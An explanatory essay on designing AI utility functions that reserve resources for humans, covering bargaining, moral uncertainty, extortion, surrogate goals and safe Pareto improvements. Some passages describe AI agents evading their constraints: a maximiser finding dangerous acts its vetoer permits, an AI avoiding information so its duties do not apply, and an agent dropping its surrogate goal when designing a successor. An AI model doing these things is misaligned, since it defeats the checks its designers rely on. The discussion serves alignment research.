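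Barrington uses another example to show that absolutists do not maximise expected value. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. Pulling the trigger will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths if the chamber about to fire is loaded, and will only frighten her if it is empty.

Suppose we round a 1% risk of killing down to zero. Ronnie should then pull the trigger if it would save enough people. But if he knew the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid it, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he should refrain whether or not the chamber is loaded, yet pull the trigger when he doesn't know which. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which an act is right before we know the answer to a question if it would be right given any answer. Every agent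 that maximises expected utility obeys that principle, so a designer who wants Barrington's rule has to add it to the utility function as a separate restriction on acts. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) calls his fuller theory "Filtered Maximization", in which the agent filters out acts that do too badly by its duties, then maximises expected value among the rest.

Someone could lead such an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards, so critics may call it irrational. Barrington replies that an absolutist does not judge acts only by their outcomes, so ending up with less value does not make its choices mistaken. That answers the charge of irrationality, but in practice the agent may still have a reason to avoid information. Ronnie has a reason not to look inside the revolver, because knowing what is there would stop him from doing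 what he now expects to save lives. An AI with a valuable but dangerous project might similarly avoid finding out whether the project will kill people. The designer would need to give the AI a further duty to investigate.

Another objection is that a capable AI would learn to drop its duties because they reduce its reward. Barrington replies that this depends on how developers train it. They could penalise it for taking unacceptable risks, such as prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when no harm results. They could also train two parts, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks the dangerous ones. The maximiser would learn that proposing forbidden acts earns no reward. But it would learn what the vetoer blocks, which may differ from what is dangerous, and a much more capable maximiser would probably find dangerous acts that the vetoer allows.

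Prohibitions have one great advantage over floors because the agent can obey them without devoting galaxies to defence. For the same reason, they do nothing to protect humans from a rival AI, a natural disaster or neglect. A duty to prevent human deaths would cover these threats, but it would again raise the question of how many resources to devote to guarding humans. D'Alessandro (2024) argues more generally in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI governed by standard moral rules need not be especially safe, although such rules look attractive because they are popular and concerned with avoiding harm.

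The wording of a prohibition also matters. Barrington mentions an AI that is forbidden to kill people but makes their lives so miserable that they kill themselves. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors might likewise claim that it had killed nobody and only used some sunlight. A rule against taking humans' resources would cover that case, but only once the designer had decided how much belongs to humans.

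## Setting the weights by bargaining and moral trade

How much humans get depends on how much weight the agent gives them relative to everything else. Every design so far contains such a weight, whether as the ceiling A, the bonus M or a multiplier on a logarithm, and the designer chose it. Moral theories disagree about the right weight. An alternative is to ask what weight the parties themselves would agree on, which makes part of the problem a bargaining problem.

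### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Suppose that humans, another party, and the agent all have preferences that fit expected utility, and that the agent prefers one plan to another whenever both parties do. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the two parties' functions.

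Group prioritarianism violates the condition about unanimous preferences, even though that condition seems harmless. Suppose each side wants to maximize its own expected welfare. A sure compromise gives each side 0.5. A coin toss gives the winner 1 and the loser 0.02, so each side expects 0.51 and prefers the toss. If goodness is the sum of the square roots of each side's welfare, it is about 1.41 for the compromise and 1.14 for the toss, so the agent imposes the compromise even though both sides prefer the toss.

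*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. It advises designers who feel the need for an extra term, such as one for equality, to give up the term and keep the axioms. If human wants level off, the place to represent this is inside the human utility function. (The theorem assumes that the parties agree about probabilities. If they don't, the weights may have to shift as evidence arrives.)

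The theorem leaves the weights open, and an example shows how much depends on them. As before, R is all the resources and h is what humans get, but humans now value h at h/(h + s), so s is the amount that gives them half of the most they could want. The other party, which speaks for digital minds, values the remainder, R − h, linearly. Set R at 1 and s at 10⁻¹⁰, or two of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. If human utility has weight w and the other party's has weight 1, the agent maximises

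w × h/(h + s) + (1 − h),

and the best h is √(ws) − s.

| Weight on humans, w | Human share | Fraction of the most humans could want |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ or less | None | 0% |
| One millionth | 0.000001% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| One million | 1% | 99.999999% |

The weight changes by a factor of a trillion between the second row and the last, yet humans still get at least 99% of what they could want and take at most 1% of resources. If human wants level off like this, a designer doesn't need a precise weight to get the share of resources roughly right. The weight matters more for how much risk to humans the agent will accept. At a weight of one millionth, it would accept human extinction in exchange for slightly more than a millionth of all resources.

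### Giving each side an equal say

A weight of 1 looks even-handed only because both functions run from 0 to 1. Utility has no natural unit, so someone could multiply the human function by a million and still call a weight of 1 equal. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* is about finding a scale that would give different people, or different moral theories, an "equal say".

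The simplest method gives every function the same range, from its worst option to its best. The paper rejects this method with a case about Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. On her utilitarian view, value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equal ranges make one lie as serious as the whole distance between the extremes, so under this method she must not lie. The result would be the same if her confidence in the absolute rule were only 0.000001%.

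The paper tentatively favours equalising the functions' variances, which measure how widely each function's values spread around their average. This scales up any function that is nearly flat over most options. The human function is very flat because nearly every way of dividing the universe gives humans almost all they want. If every division is equally likely, this method sets w at about 29,000 and raises the human share from 0.001% to 0.17%.

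But the variance depends on how likely each option is, and the paper uses the decision-maker's probabilities before seeing any evidence. Suppose the decision-maker starts with a 50% probability that humans die out and the other party gets everything. Human utility then varies much more, w falls to about 0.65, and the human share drops to 0.0008%. A designer who thinks extinction is more likely therefore gives humans less weight, which is an odd result for a method meant to be fair to them.

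Shulman and Bostrom have deeper objections to any method that looks only at the structure of preferences. Such a method might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. It would ignore emotion, which we normally use to judge how strongly someone wants something. It would also give parties with power and good alternatives no more weight than parties with neither, so the powerful might refuse to cooperate. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a theory based on bargaining could deal with this last objection.

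### The Nash bargaining solution

In a bargaining problem, the parties can all gain by cooperating, but they disagree about which deal to make. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that they choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Suppose one deal gives each party a gain of 4 and another gives them gains of 2 and 6. The products are 16 and 12, so Nash's solution is the equal deal.

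Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only this solution satisfies:

- Rescaling a party's utility function changes nothing.
- No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing a deal that the parties would have turned down anyway changes nothing.

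The condition about rescaling is especially useful here because the designer no longer has to find a common unit for human and digital preferences.

Suppose that humans and the other party both get zero without an agreement. Nash's solution then maximises

h/(h + s) × (R − h).

Setting the slope to zero gives h² + 2sh = sR, and so

h = √(sR + s²) − s,

which is very close to √(sR) when s is small. With R at 1 and s at 10⁻¹⁰, h is 0.00001. Humans receive 0.001% of resources, or 200,000 galaxies, and about 99.999% of the most they could want. The other party also gets about 99.999% of its maximum.

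Under the ceiling in the previous section, the amount humans got did not depend on R. Here it grows with the square root of R, so a universe with 100 times the resources would give humans ten times as much in total but a tenth of the share. In this example, Nash's formula leads to the same equation as a rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

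It would be a mistake to make the agent maximise the product itself. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show that doing so violates one of the axioms of expected utility, because mixing the same third possibility into two options can change which is better. The designer can avoid this by working out the bargain once and then building in the weights that reproduce it. Each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. Both gains are about 0.99999, so the weights are practically equal and the agent maximises

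U = h/(h + s) + (R − h)/R.

This function protects humans much better than total welfare did. The earlier example offered a 90% chance of a shared future or a 90.1% chance of one without humans, with nothing of value if the chosen option failed. The first option now scores about 1.80 and the second 0.90, so the agent chooses the shared future. But human survival counts only as much as it did with a bonus of M = 1, so bargaining can justify a weight that leaves humans less safe than the designer wanted.

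The parties also have to bargain over everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is torn between two moral theories and faces two decisions. One theory puts more weight on where she donates a million dollars, and the other on whether she kills one person or lets two die. If she applies Nash's solution to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and both theories score 0 on average. If she considers the decisions together, she follows each theory on the decision it weights more heavily, and both score 9 out of a possible 10. Similarly, bargaining over each galaxy separately would amount to a series of coin tosses, and humans would end up with about half of the universe.

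### What each side could get without a deal

The disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail, affects the human share far more than the choice of bargaining rule does. In the table, only the disagreement point changes, and both utility functions stay the same.

| If there is no deal | Human share after bargaining | Fraction of the most humans could want |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides get nothing | 0.001% | 99.999% |
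| They fight for everything, with even odds | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| They fight, and humans have a 1% chance | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| Humans get nothing and the other party gets 90% | 0.0003% | 99.997% |
| Humans get nothing and the other party gets all but a millionth | 0.000001% | 99% |
| Humans secure 90% of what they could want and the other party gets nothing | 0.003% | 99.9997% |
| Each side keeps half for certain | 50% | Almost 100% |
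| The other party gets everything | None | 0% |

A better fallback improves a party's terms, but the effect is usually modest. If humans have only a 1% chance of winning a fight, they get a tenth of what they would get with even odds, which still gives them nearly all they want.

The other party values resources linearly, so it is indifferent between a fight with even odds of winning everything and a guaranteed half. For humans, the fight has a utility of about 0.5 and the guaranteed half almost 1. Humans who might lose everything will therefore accept a tiny share to avoid the risk, but if they already own half, they have no reason to give any of it up, at least when the parties are bargaining only over resources.

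This fits an older result about risk aversion, which is the form levelling-off wants take when people choose between gambles. In Nash's solution, risk aversion is a disadvantage when the parties divide goods without risk. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that it can become an advantage when a deal might leave someone worse off than no deal, because a more cautious party then needs better terms to accept. So humans should get more than 0.001% for a deal that might wipe them out. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* describes the link between caution and weak bargaining as "highly fragile", which is a reason not to rely heavily on the general rule.

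According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method of this kind is also vulnerable to lying unless it lets a single party dictate the result. If humans claimed that s was a millionth instead of a ten-billionth, their share would rise from 0.001% to 0.1%. The designer therefore has to estimate s from evidence about what people want, rather than just ask them for the number.

### Moral trade

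So far the two sides have divided a single, uniform resource. Real resources differ, and Forethought thinks this could make trade between moral views extremely valuable. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. As in Bostrom's compromise, the majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia while the utilitarians filled the other galaxies. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine, even if one had started with much less power.

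Groups can also trade because they care about different places, because some want benefits sooner, or because they feel differently about risk. This matters when humans already own half of everything. Suppose they face a 1% chance of extinction, and the other party offers to cut it to 0.5% in return for nearly all of their half. If humans keep 0.001%, their expected utility rises from 0.990 to about 0.995, and the other party gains almost half the universe. Humans who start with a large claim may therefore trade away most of it if another party can make them safer.

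Forethought calls two views resource-compatible when the same resources can serve both at once. Its example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy people who value only bliss as well as people who mainly value wisdom. If such a society achieved 80% of what each group wanted, both groups would prefer it to an even split of the resources, which would give each 50%.

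Views that a small share can satisfy have the most to offer in trades like these. Two linear views usually gain little from trading with each other, since whatever one receives the other loses, unless some combination suits both. Similar views may even gain less from trade than very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and no act of worship can serve both. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

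This could be bad for digital minds. People who want to fill distant galaxies with happy minds may disagree about which experiences are best, and they will have rivals who want the galaxies for themselves. Forethought roughly guesses that people with altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among those with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of that group. In that case, keeping the human share small would free up resources without ensuring that much of them went to anyone's welfare.

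The timing of the bargain matters too. Forethought points out that people may have some wants that level off quickly as their resources grow and others that are linear in resources. If they bargain while poor, a small share may give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, only the linear wants remain unmet, and these are much harder to satisfy.

For example, human utility might include a small linear term, as in h/(h + s) + 0.01h. If humans bargain at the start, with nothing to fall back on, they still settle for about 0.001% of the universe. If they already own that 0.001% and then bargain over the rest, which nobody gets without a deal, Nash's solution gives them about half, because their utility from further resources is almost entirely linear. Bargaining later multiplies their share by about 50,000, even though their preferences haven't changed. A designer who wants most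 resources to go to other ends should therefore settle the human share before people become rich, and treat that settlement as covering their later wants.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats, such as promising to mistreat animals unless someone who cares about them pays. Forethought thinks that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates.

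### When the designer is unsure which theory is right

A designer with nobody to bargain with may still have reason to reserve some resources for humans, because the moral theory that favours digital minds could be wrong. Whether the designer should set aside a share for this reason depends on how they handle moral uncertainty.

The most popular method treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. It multiplies an option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Kaczmarek and colleagues show how this can give everything to one side. Jane is 60% confident in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good paying for deworming pills as for soup kitchens, and 40% confident in a theory on which the reverse is true. Each percentage point of her fortune she moves to deworming adds 0.8 to the expected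 total, so deworming gets all of it. By the same reasoning, a designer who was 60% confident in total utilitarianism and thought the alternative valued human resources linearly would leave humans nothing.

Values that level off make this less likely, but they don't rule it out. Suppose the designer is 99% confident in a theory that values human flourishing at h/(h + s), and only 1% confident in total utilitarianism. Humans still get nothing if the universe's value under utilitarianism is about a trillion times the value of human flourishing under the first theory. Such a ratio is easy to imagine if both are measured in good lives, since on Bostrom's figures digital minds could outnumber humans a million billion to one.

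Shulman and Bostrom note that, on some ways of handling moral uncertainty, we should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if we think this is probably not the best use of resources. They find other approaches more plausible, on which we should set something aside for existing humans even if we think it would probably be better not to.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a method that keeps a theory from winning simply because it claims higher stakes. They imagine the theories bargaining with one another, and choose the allocation that maximises the product of the theories' gains, each raised to the power of the designer's confidence in that theory. Multiplying the utilitarian theory's numbers by a trillion doesn't change the result. If the designer has confidence p in the theory that favours humans, and both theories get zero if bargaining fails, the human share is roughly √(sp/(1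 − p)). Even when p is 1%, humans get 0.0001% of resources, which gives them about 99.99% of what they could want.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still tentatively prefer the popular method, at least in a version that puts the theories on a common scale. This is partly because, when both theories are linear, bargaining treats splitting money between two causes as no better than tossing a coin to decide which cause gets it all. People who like to split their donations would hardly be happy with that. The complaint is fair for charity but matters less here, because under a theory on which human wants level off, a guaranteed share is much better than a coin toss.

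Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different disagreement point. Each theory starts with a share of resources equal to the designer's confidence in it, and trades only if it can do better. For Jane, the disagreement point is spending 60% on deworming and 40% on soup kitchens. A designer with 1% confidence in the theory that favours humans would start with 200 million galaxies for humans. If the designer's confidence were 60%, humans would start with most of the universe, and the designer would have to hope they traded it away. Newberry and Ord (2021) offer another alternative, modelled on a parliament, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

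### Those with nothing to bargain with

The most serious objection to bargaining is that it rewards power. Shulman and Bostrom say that it comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right, and that it offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what they can offer in return. In the table of disagreement points, humans get nothing if the other party can take everything without a deal. Humans would be in this position if they waited to bargain with a finished superintelligence that did not care about them.

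Caring about the weak does not automatically fix the problem, even when the bargaining is imaginary. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could save a child's life with the money he has set aside for his dream car. He is fairly confident in common-sense morality, which permits either choice, but he suspects that a more demanding theory is right. The demanding theory's representative asks for all the money. Common-sense morality's representative does not mind how George spends it, so the demanding theory's representative has nothing to offer in exchange.

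A designer can reply that the bargain should be hypothetical, with a fair disagreement point instead of the real one. Starting both sides at zero, for example, ignores who would win a fight. But the designer then has to decide what is fair by their own moral judgment, and the bargaining formula only works out the consequences. The formula still seems useful, because people who disagree about almost everything else might accept that neither side should profit from being able to destroy the other. If human wants level off as resources grow, the formula then gives humans a definite and fairly small share.

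Digital minds are the powerless party at the moment, and most or all of them do not exist yet. A real bargain held today would give them only what people chose to give, so someone has to represent them, and the designer must decide how many seats they get. Suppose humanity has one seat, each digital mind has its own and wants resources only for itself, and everyone starts at zero. With a million digital minds, humans still get 99% of the most they could want. With ten billion, they get 38%, and the figure keeps falling as the minds copy themselves. The designer can prevent this by giving digital minds a fixed total weight to divide among themselves, regardless of their number. The historical definition of humanity already stops people from enlarging their share in the same way.

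## Guarding the share against threats and bad trades

Even if humans get a fair share in the bargain, other agents could exploit the arrangement in two ways, which need different defences. Far more capable agents might obtain the share through trades, debts, persuasion or political change. Or a rival might leave the share alone and threaten to hurt people, knowing that the agent that looks after them will make concessions to keep them safe.

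### Losing the share by consent

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owning capital will not by default keep humans in charge of a competitive AI economy, even if they start out with all of it. It accepts that humans could stay in charge through ownership and live off their capital, as some people expect, and calls this perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view.

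Ownership depends on somebody enforcing it. States now protect their citizens partly because they need people's work, taxes and military service, and AI would remove much of that need. Owners also have to judge the offers they receive. An agent much cleverer than its customers could write contracts they don't understand, lend them money against their share, or lobby to change property law, all without breaking today's rules. Even if each deal took only 1% of what humans had left, a thousand deals would leave them with about 0.004% of their original share.

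Digital minds could also outvote humans, and Forethought points out that a majority can ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. Forethought also expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. These would help secure the human share but would also make a disastrous sale of it permanent.

The simplest remedy is a share that nobody can sell, give away or lose to a creditor. The rule would also have to cover long leases and loans, since a billion-year lease is effectively a sale. Forethought considers a similar scheme for space, in which everyone gets an equal share with limited rights to trade. It objects that many resources would go to people who have no use for them, waste them or use them to do harm.

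A ban on sales matters more when the share is large. It keeps almost nothing from other ends if humans have one galaxy, but if they have half the universe, it also rules out the previous section's trade, in which they gave up nearly all of their half to reduce the risk of extinction. Individuals would notice the loss of freedom more. Someone with a claim to twelve stars who wants only a house by the sea could not sell eleven of them to pay for something else. Letting people spend the income from their stars, but not sell the stars, would restore much of that freedom.

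A trustee would be more flexible. It would be a separate AI that holds the share, negotiates for humans and sells when the terms are good. The long-run optimiser would be a poor trustee, because it may gain from every star it can persuade humans to give up. A trustee should have no stake in other uses of the resources, and would need to be about as capable as the agents it negotiates with. The designer would then have to get a second utility function right, and people would lose the final say. If the trustee refuses a sale they want, they may not be able to tell whether it is protecting them or ruling them. A right to dismiss the trustee would help, but a skilled persuader could talk people into dismissing a good one.

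The designer could instead put the test in the utility function, so that a trade counts as a loss unless the people affected would accept it on informed reflection. But "informed reflection" is vague. As Forethought explains, somebody has to decide how to resolve conflicts among a person's preferences, how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments should persuade them, and how far their views may change. If there are no objective moral truths to guide reflection, different procedures will probably lead to different answers.

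An agent that wants a trade could look for a procedure that approves it. Suppose each of 100 procedures has a 5% chance of approving a bad trade and a 95% chance of approving a good one.

| Approvals required | Bad trades that pass | Good trades that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 100 | 99.4% | Practically all |
| At least 90 | Practically none | About 99% |
| All 100 | Practically none | 0.6% |

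Requiring 90 approvals works very well here, but only because the example assumes that the procedures make mistakes independently. A clever agent might mislead all of them in the same way. The test also restricts people's freedom, because it lets imagined versions of them overrule their actual choices. Someone who wants to give their stars to a monastery could be blocked because a wiser version of them would have kept the stars. The test is less objectionable if it can only block trades, and never approve one that the real person has refused.

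A ban on selling the capital seems the best choice for a share as small as one galaxy, because it takes little from anyone else and is hard to reinterpret. Trustees and reflection tests are more useful for anything humans own beyond that.

### How concern for humans becomes a lever

A ban on sales does not prevent extortion, because the ransom can come from resources meant for other ends. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threat as a bargaining problem. If the rival carries out the threat, the target loses T and the rival loses C. The threat's credibility is α, which runs from 0 to 1, so without a deal the two sides expect to lose αT and αC. This is the disagreement point. If the target pays a ransom R, it is better off by αT − R and the rival by αC + R. Nash's solution maximises

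(αT − R)(αC + R),

and setting the slope to zero gives

R = α(T − C)/2.

T increases with the weight an agent's utility function puts on human suffering. The table is based on the assumptions that α is 0.5 and that the rival would lose the equivalent of two galaxies by hurting humans. All amounts are in galaxies, with the agent's payoff first in each pair.

| Harm to humans, as the agent values it (T) | Payoffs if the rival carries out the threat | Payoffs if the agent pays |
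|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −2 | No ransom |
| 10 | −10, −2 | −2, +2 |
| 100 | −100, −2 | −24.5, +24.5 |
| 1,000 | −1,000, −2 | −249.5, +249.5 |

For large T, the ransom is about a quarter of T, so a tenfold increase in concern raises the ransom roughly tenfold. The exact fraction deserves little weight because, according to the paper, the right disagreement point for a threat is debatable.

Extortion is a serious problem for the earlier designs. Under the ceiling that gave humans one galaxy, the agent treats human extinction as being as bad as losing 72,000 galaxies, so someone threatening to kill everyone could extract about 18,000. With a bonus of M = 1 for keeping humans above the floor, extinction is as bad as losing everything else, and the amount rises to about five billion galaxies, or a quarter of the total. With M = 100, the agent would hand over everything. Extortion could therefore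 take far more from other ends than guarding humans does, which used only 0.1% of resources in the earlier example with M = 1. The designer cannot simply lower the weight, because an agent that values human survival at less than a galaxy will let us die to gain one.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, mentions Stuart Armstrong's proposal to cut off the utility function at a certain level, so that making a threat worse beyond that level adds nothing. With a cut-off at T = 10, no ransom in the table would exceed two galaxies. But the agent would then treat harms of 10 and 1,000 as equally bad, and would do nothing to prevent the larger harm if the smaller one had already happened.

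### When someone carries out the threat

Forethought argues that executed threats could be especially damaging because some harms may take far fewer resources to create than any good that could compensate for them. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone, and it admits that it has not looked deeply into the subject. Few people publish on threats, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

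The damage from an executed threat depends on how a view combines goods and bads. Joint counting subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling. Separate counting applies a ceiling to each total before subtracting. As an example, suppose the function is again D/(D + 1), where D is the number of stars that hold a utopia or, for bads, an equal amount of suffering, and a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars.

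| Stars used for suffering | Score with joint counting | Score with separate counting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 1 | Almost 1 | Just under 0.5 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 million | Almost 1 | 0.000001 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, using one part in 10²² of resources for bads is enough to keep a future below 0.5, the threshold Forethought sets for a mostly great future. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, an even smaller share is enough.

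Forethought then considers what would happen if executed threats used a small but meaningful fraction of all resources.

| Moral view | Prospects for a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint counting, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely |
| Ceiling, joint counting, bads much heavier | Unlikely |
| Ceiling, separate counting | Unlikely, with a total value of zero or less |
| No ceiling, bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
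| No ceiling, bads much heavier | Unlikely |

If people could prevent such threats, trade would probably bring about a mostly great future on every view except the linear ones. Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires sacrifices.

Joint counting gives the most hopeful result, but it has a strange implication. Under it, a future with a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, is worth no more than extinction. Adding a utopia around one star would then bring that future to the threshold for a mostly great one, although almost nothing has changed. Forethought thinks separate counting is more natural.

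The choice also affects how much a rival can extort. With separate counting, an agent would give up all but one of its 10²² good stars to prevent one star's worth of suffering, because a single utopia scores 0.5 and the alternative scores slightly less. Anyone who controls one star could therefore extort almost everything the agent has. With joint counting, the agent would give up only two stars, but happiness elsewhere could make up for torture. A designer who rejects both results could count suffering separately but put a low limit on how much it can subtract from the score. An agent at that limit would have no reason to prevent further suffering, which is also the problem with Armstrong's cut-off.

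### Refusing to pay

Threatening an agent is pointless if it can prove that it never gives in. A rival that carries out the threat anyway loses C and gains nothing. Suppose an agent that gives in receives ten threats with T = 100, while one that refuses receives one such threat, which the rival carries out half the time. The agent that gives in loses 245 galaxies, and the one that refuses loses an expected 50.

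Refusing is much better by the agent's own standard, but the 245 galaxies come from other ends, while the 50 is harm to people. A refusal policy protects resources by accepting some risk to humans, and that risk could exceed the requirement's limits.

Another of Baumann's concerns is that a policy that makes rivals worse off gives them a reason to punish it, to discourage others from adopting it. The punishment would fall on whatever the agent originally cared about, in this case humans. He suggests that such policies might still be valuable despite this. The agent would also need to distinguish threats from ordinary offers, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. If a rival says it will stop protecting humans unless the agent pays, it could be extorting money or charging for a service.

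Delays in learning about commitments can also lead to conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource. If each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, both may make the demand, and neither successor can back down. They could then end up in the conflict that each AI hoped to prevent. An AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the other side has already made an incompatible one, but the other side could exploit that promise by demanding more.

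### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives blackmailers a harmless substitute to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. In Baumann's example, Alice wants to stay alive, and makes herself care just as strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. Alice may still pay, but nobody dies if she refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat.

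The surrogate should be something that almost never occurs naturally, or Alice would waste effort preventing it. Bigger spheres should be worse, so that a blackmailer who wants to raise the stakes threatens to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Above all, the blackmailer has to believe that Alice really cares, but once she does, she has a reason to keep it secret. An AI that starts out with the goal, in a form that others can inspect, could more easily convince them.

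The surrogate threat should also be about as attractive to the blackmailer as the original. In the bargaining model, a surrogate that uses less of the rival's resources reduces C and so raises the ransom. At T = 10, reducing C from 2 to 0 raises the ransom from 2 to 2.5 galaxies. If the surrogate uses too many resources, the rival will go back to threatening humans. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies matching the two threats as a major obstacle, because either side may not know exactly how attractive each one is.

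Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive substitute. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking the model's user, or to burn the $100 instead. They aimed to make the model as likely to give in to the substitute threat as to the ordinary one.

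Telling the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a method with three separate prompts, in which the model detects a substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation alone. The researchers separated the steps partly because the model might be less likely to give in if its prompt showed that the threat was harmless.

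They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. In these, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. These results show that engineers can produce the right responses with few side effects, at least when models such as GPT-4 choose between two answers. But the experiments included no opponent that could choose what to threaten, so they don't show whether surrogate goals would deflect threats.

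A more capable agent might also abandon the surrogate. Yudkowsky (2017) independently considered a similar device in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* and argued that it would fail. The agent would see that others threaten the surrogate only because the agent cares about it, so it would leave the surrogate out when designing a successor. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its modified goals, though he is unsure whether this is satisfactory.

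A working surrogate goal protects people from executed threats, but it doesn't reduce the ransom, so the resources for other ends remain exposed. Refusing to pay protects those resources but leaves people exposed to executed threats, so the two might work well together. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate first, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate too.

### Safe Pareto improvements

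Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it as a transformation f of the parties' strategies p such that

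U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

for every party and every p, with a strict gain for someone in at least one case.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a two-player game in which each player hopes the other will swerve, and both do terribly if neither does.

| Moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
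| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. Since this changes only the scale, each player should dare or swerve just as before. But no outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. The players therefore don't have to agree on who would have won.

The players achieve the new payoffs by writing down their moves and committing in advance to what they will do for each combination. In this version of the game, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally concede. But if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3.

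Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make it harder to agree on a particular improvement, because the players could bargain over the gains.

Another method is renegotiation. Each agent bargains as it otherwise would, but if this would lead to conflict, both switch to a less destructive outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which one AI demands 50% control over a successor's values and another demands 80%. Without renegotiation, one of them sets off a doomsday device, while with it both try to seize power but neither uses the device. Both AIs prefer this outcome, though it may still be very bad for nearby humans.

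That example shows why these agreements do not automatically protect people. They improve outcomes as measured by the agents' own utility functions, so humans benefit only if some agent's function counts them. Agents could also demand more if they expect conflict to be less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that developers might rule out such agreements by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. Building the goal in from the start would be better, especially since surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

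### Accidental sign reversal

A detailed description of what humans value can also cause harm by accident, because reversing its sign turns it into a description of what humans would most hate. Something similar happened on a small scale when engineers training a language model accidentally reversed the sign of its reward while reorganising their code. They had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The engineers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

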